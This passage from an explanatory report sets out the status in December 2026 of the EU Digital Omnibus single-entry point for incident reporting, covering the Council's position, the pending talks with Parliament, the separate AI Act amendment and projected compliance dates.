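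### Where the proposal stands in December 2026

The single-entry point is still a proposal. Governments had expected to agree on a common position in June, but a group led by Germany asked for more time, according to a notice from a Czech industry association (AAVIT, *Digital Omnibus*, 2026). They reached agreement on October 21 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the agreed position keeps the national entry points and the EU information point. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that it also includes provisions on cross-border notification. These provisions might spare Company A some duplicate reports if they let one country's entry point forward a notice to authorities in other countries.

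The Council, which represents the national governments, has to negotiate a final text with the European Parliament before the law can be adopted. Parliament had not agreed on its own position by late October. Ireland, which chairs the Council's meetings until the end of December, had aimed for a deal by then.

At the same time, the Commission proposed a separate amendment to the AI Act, which is also known as a Digital Omnibus. Parliament approved it on June 16, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and it took effect in July. It mainly postpones and simplifies rules for high-risk AI systems. None of the 14 changes that the Commission presented to governments in December 2025 concerned the duty of general-purpose model providers to report serious incidents.

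Developers would not benefit from the single-entry point soon, even if it were agreed quickly. If the law entered into force in July 2027, companies would have to start using the Commission's portal in January 2029, or in July 2029 if ENISA needed the extra six months. The Council's May draft allows 30 months for the national entry points, which would move the date to January 2030.
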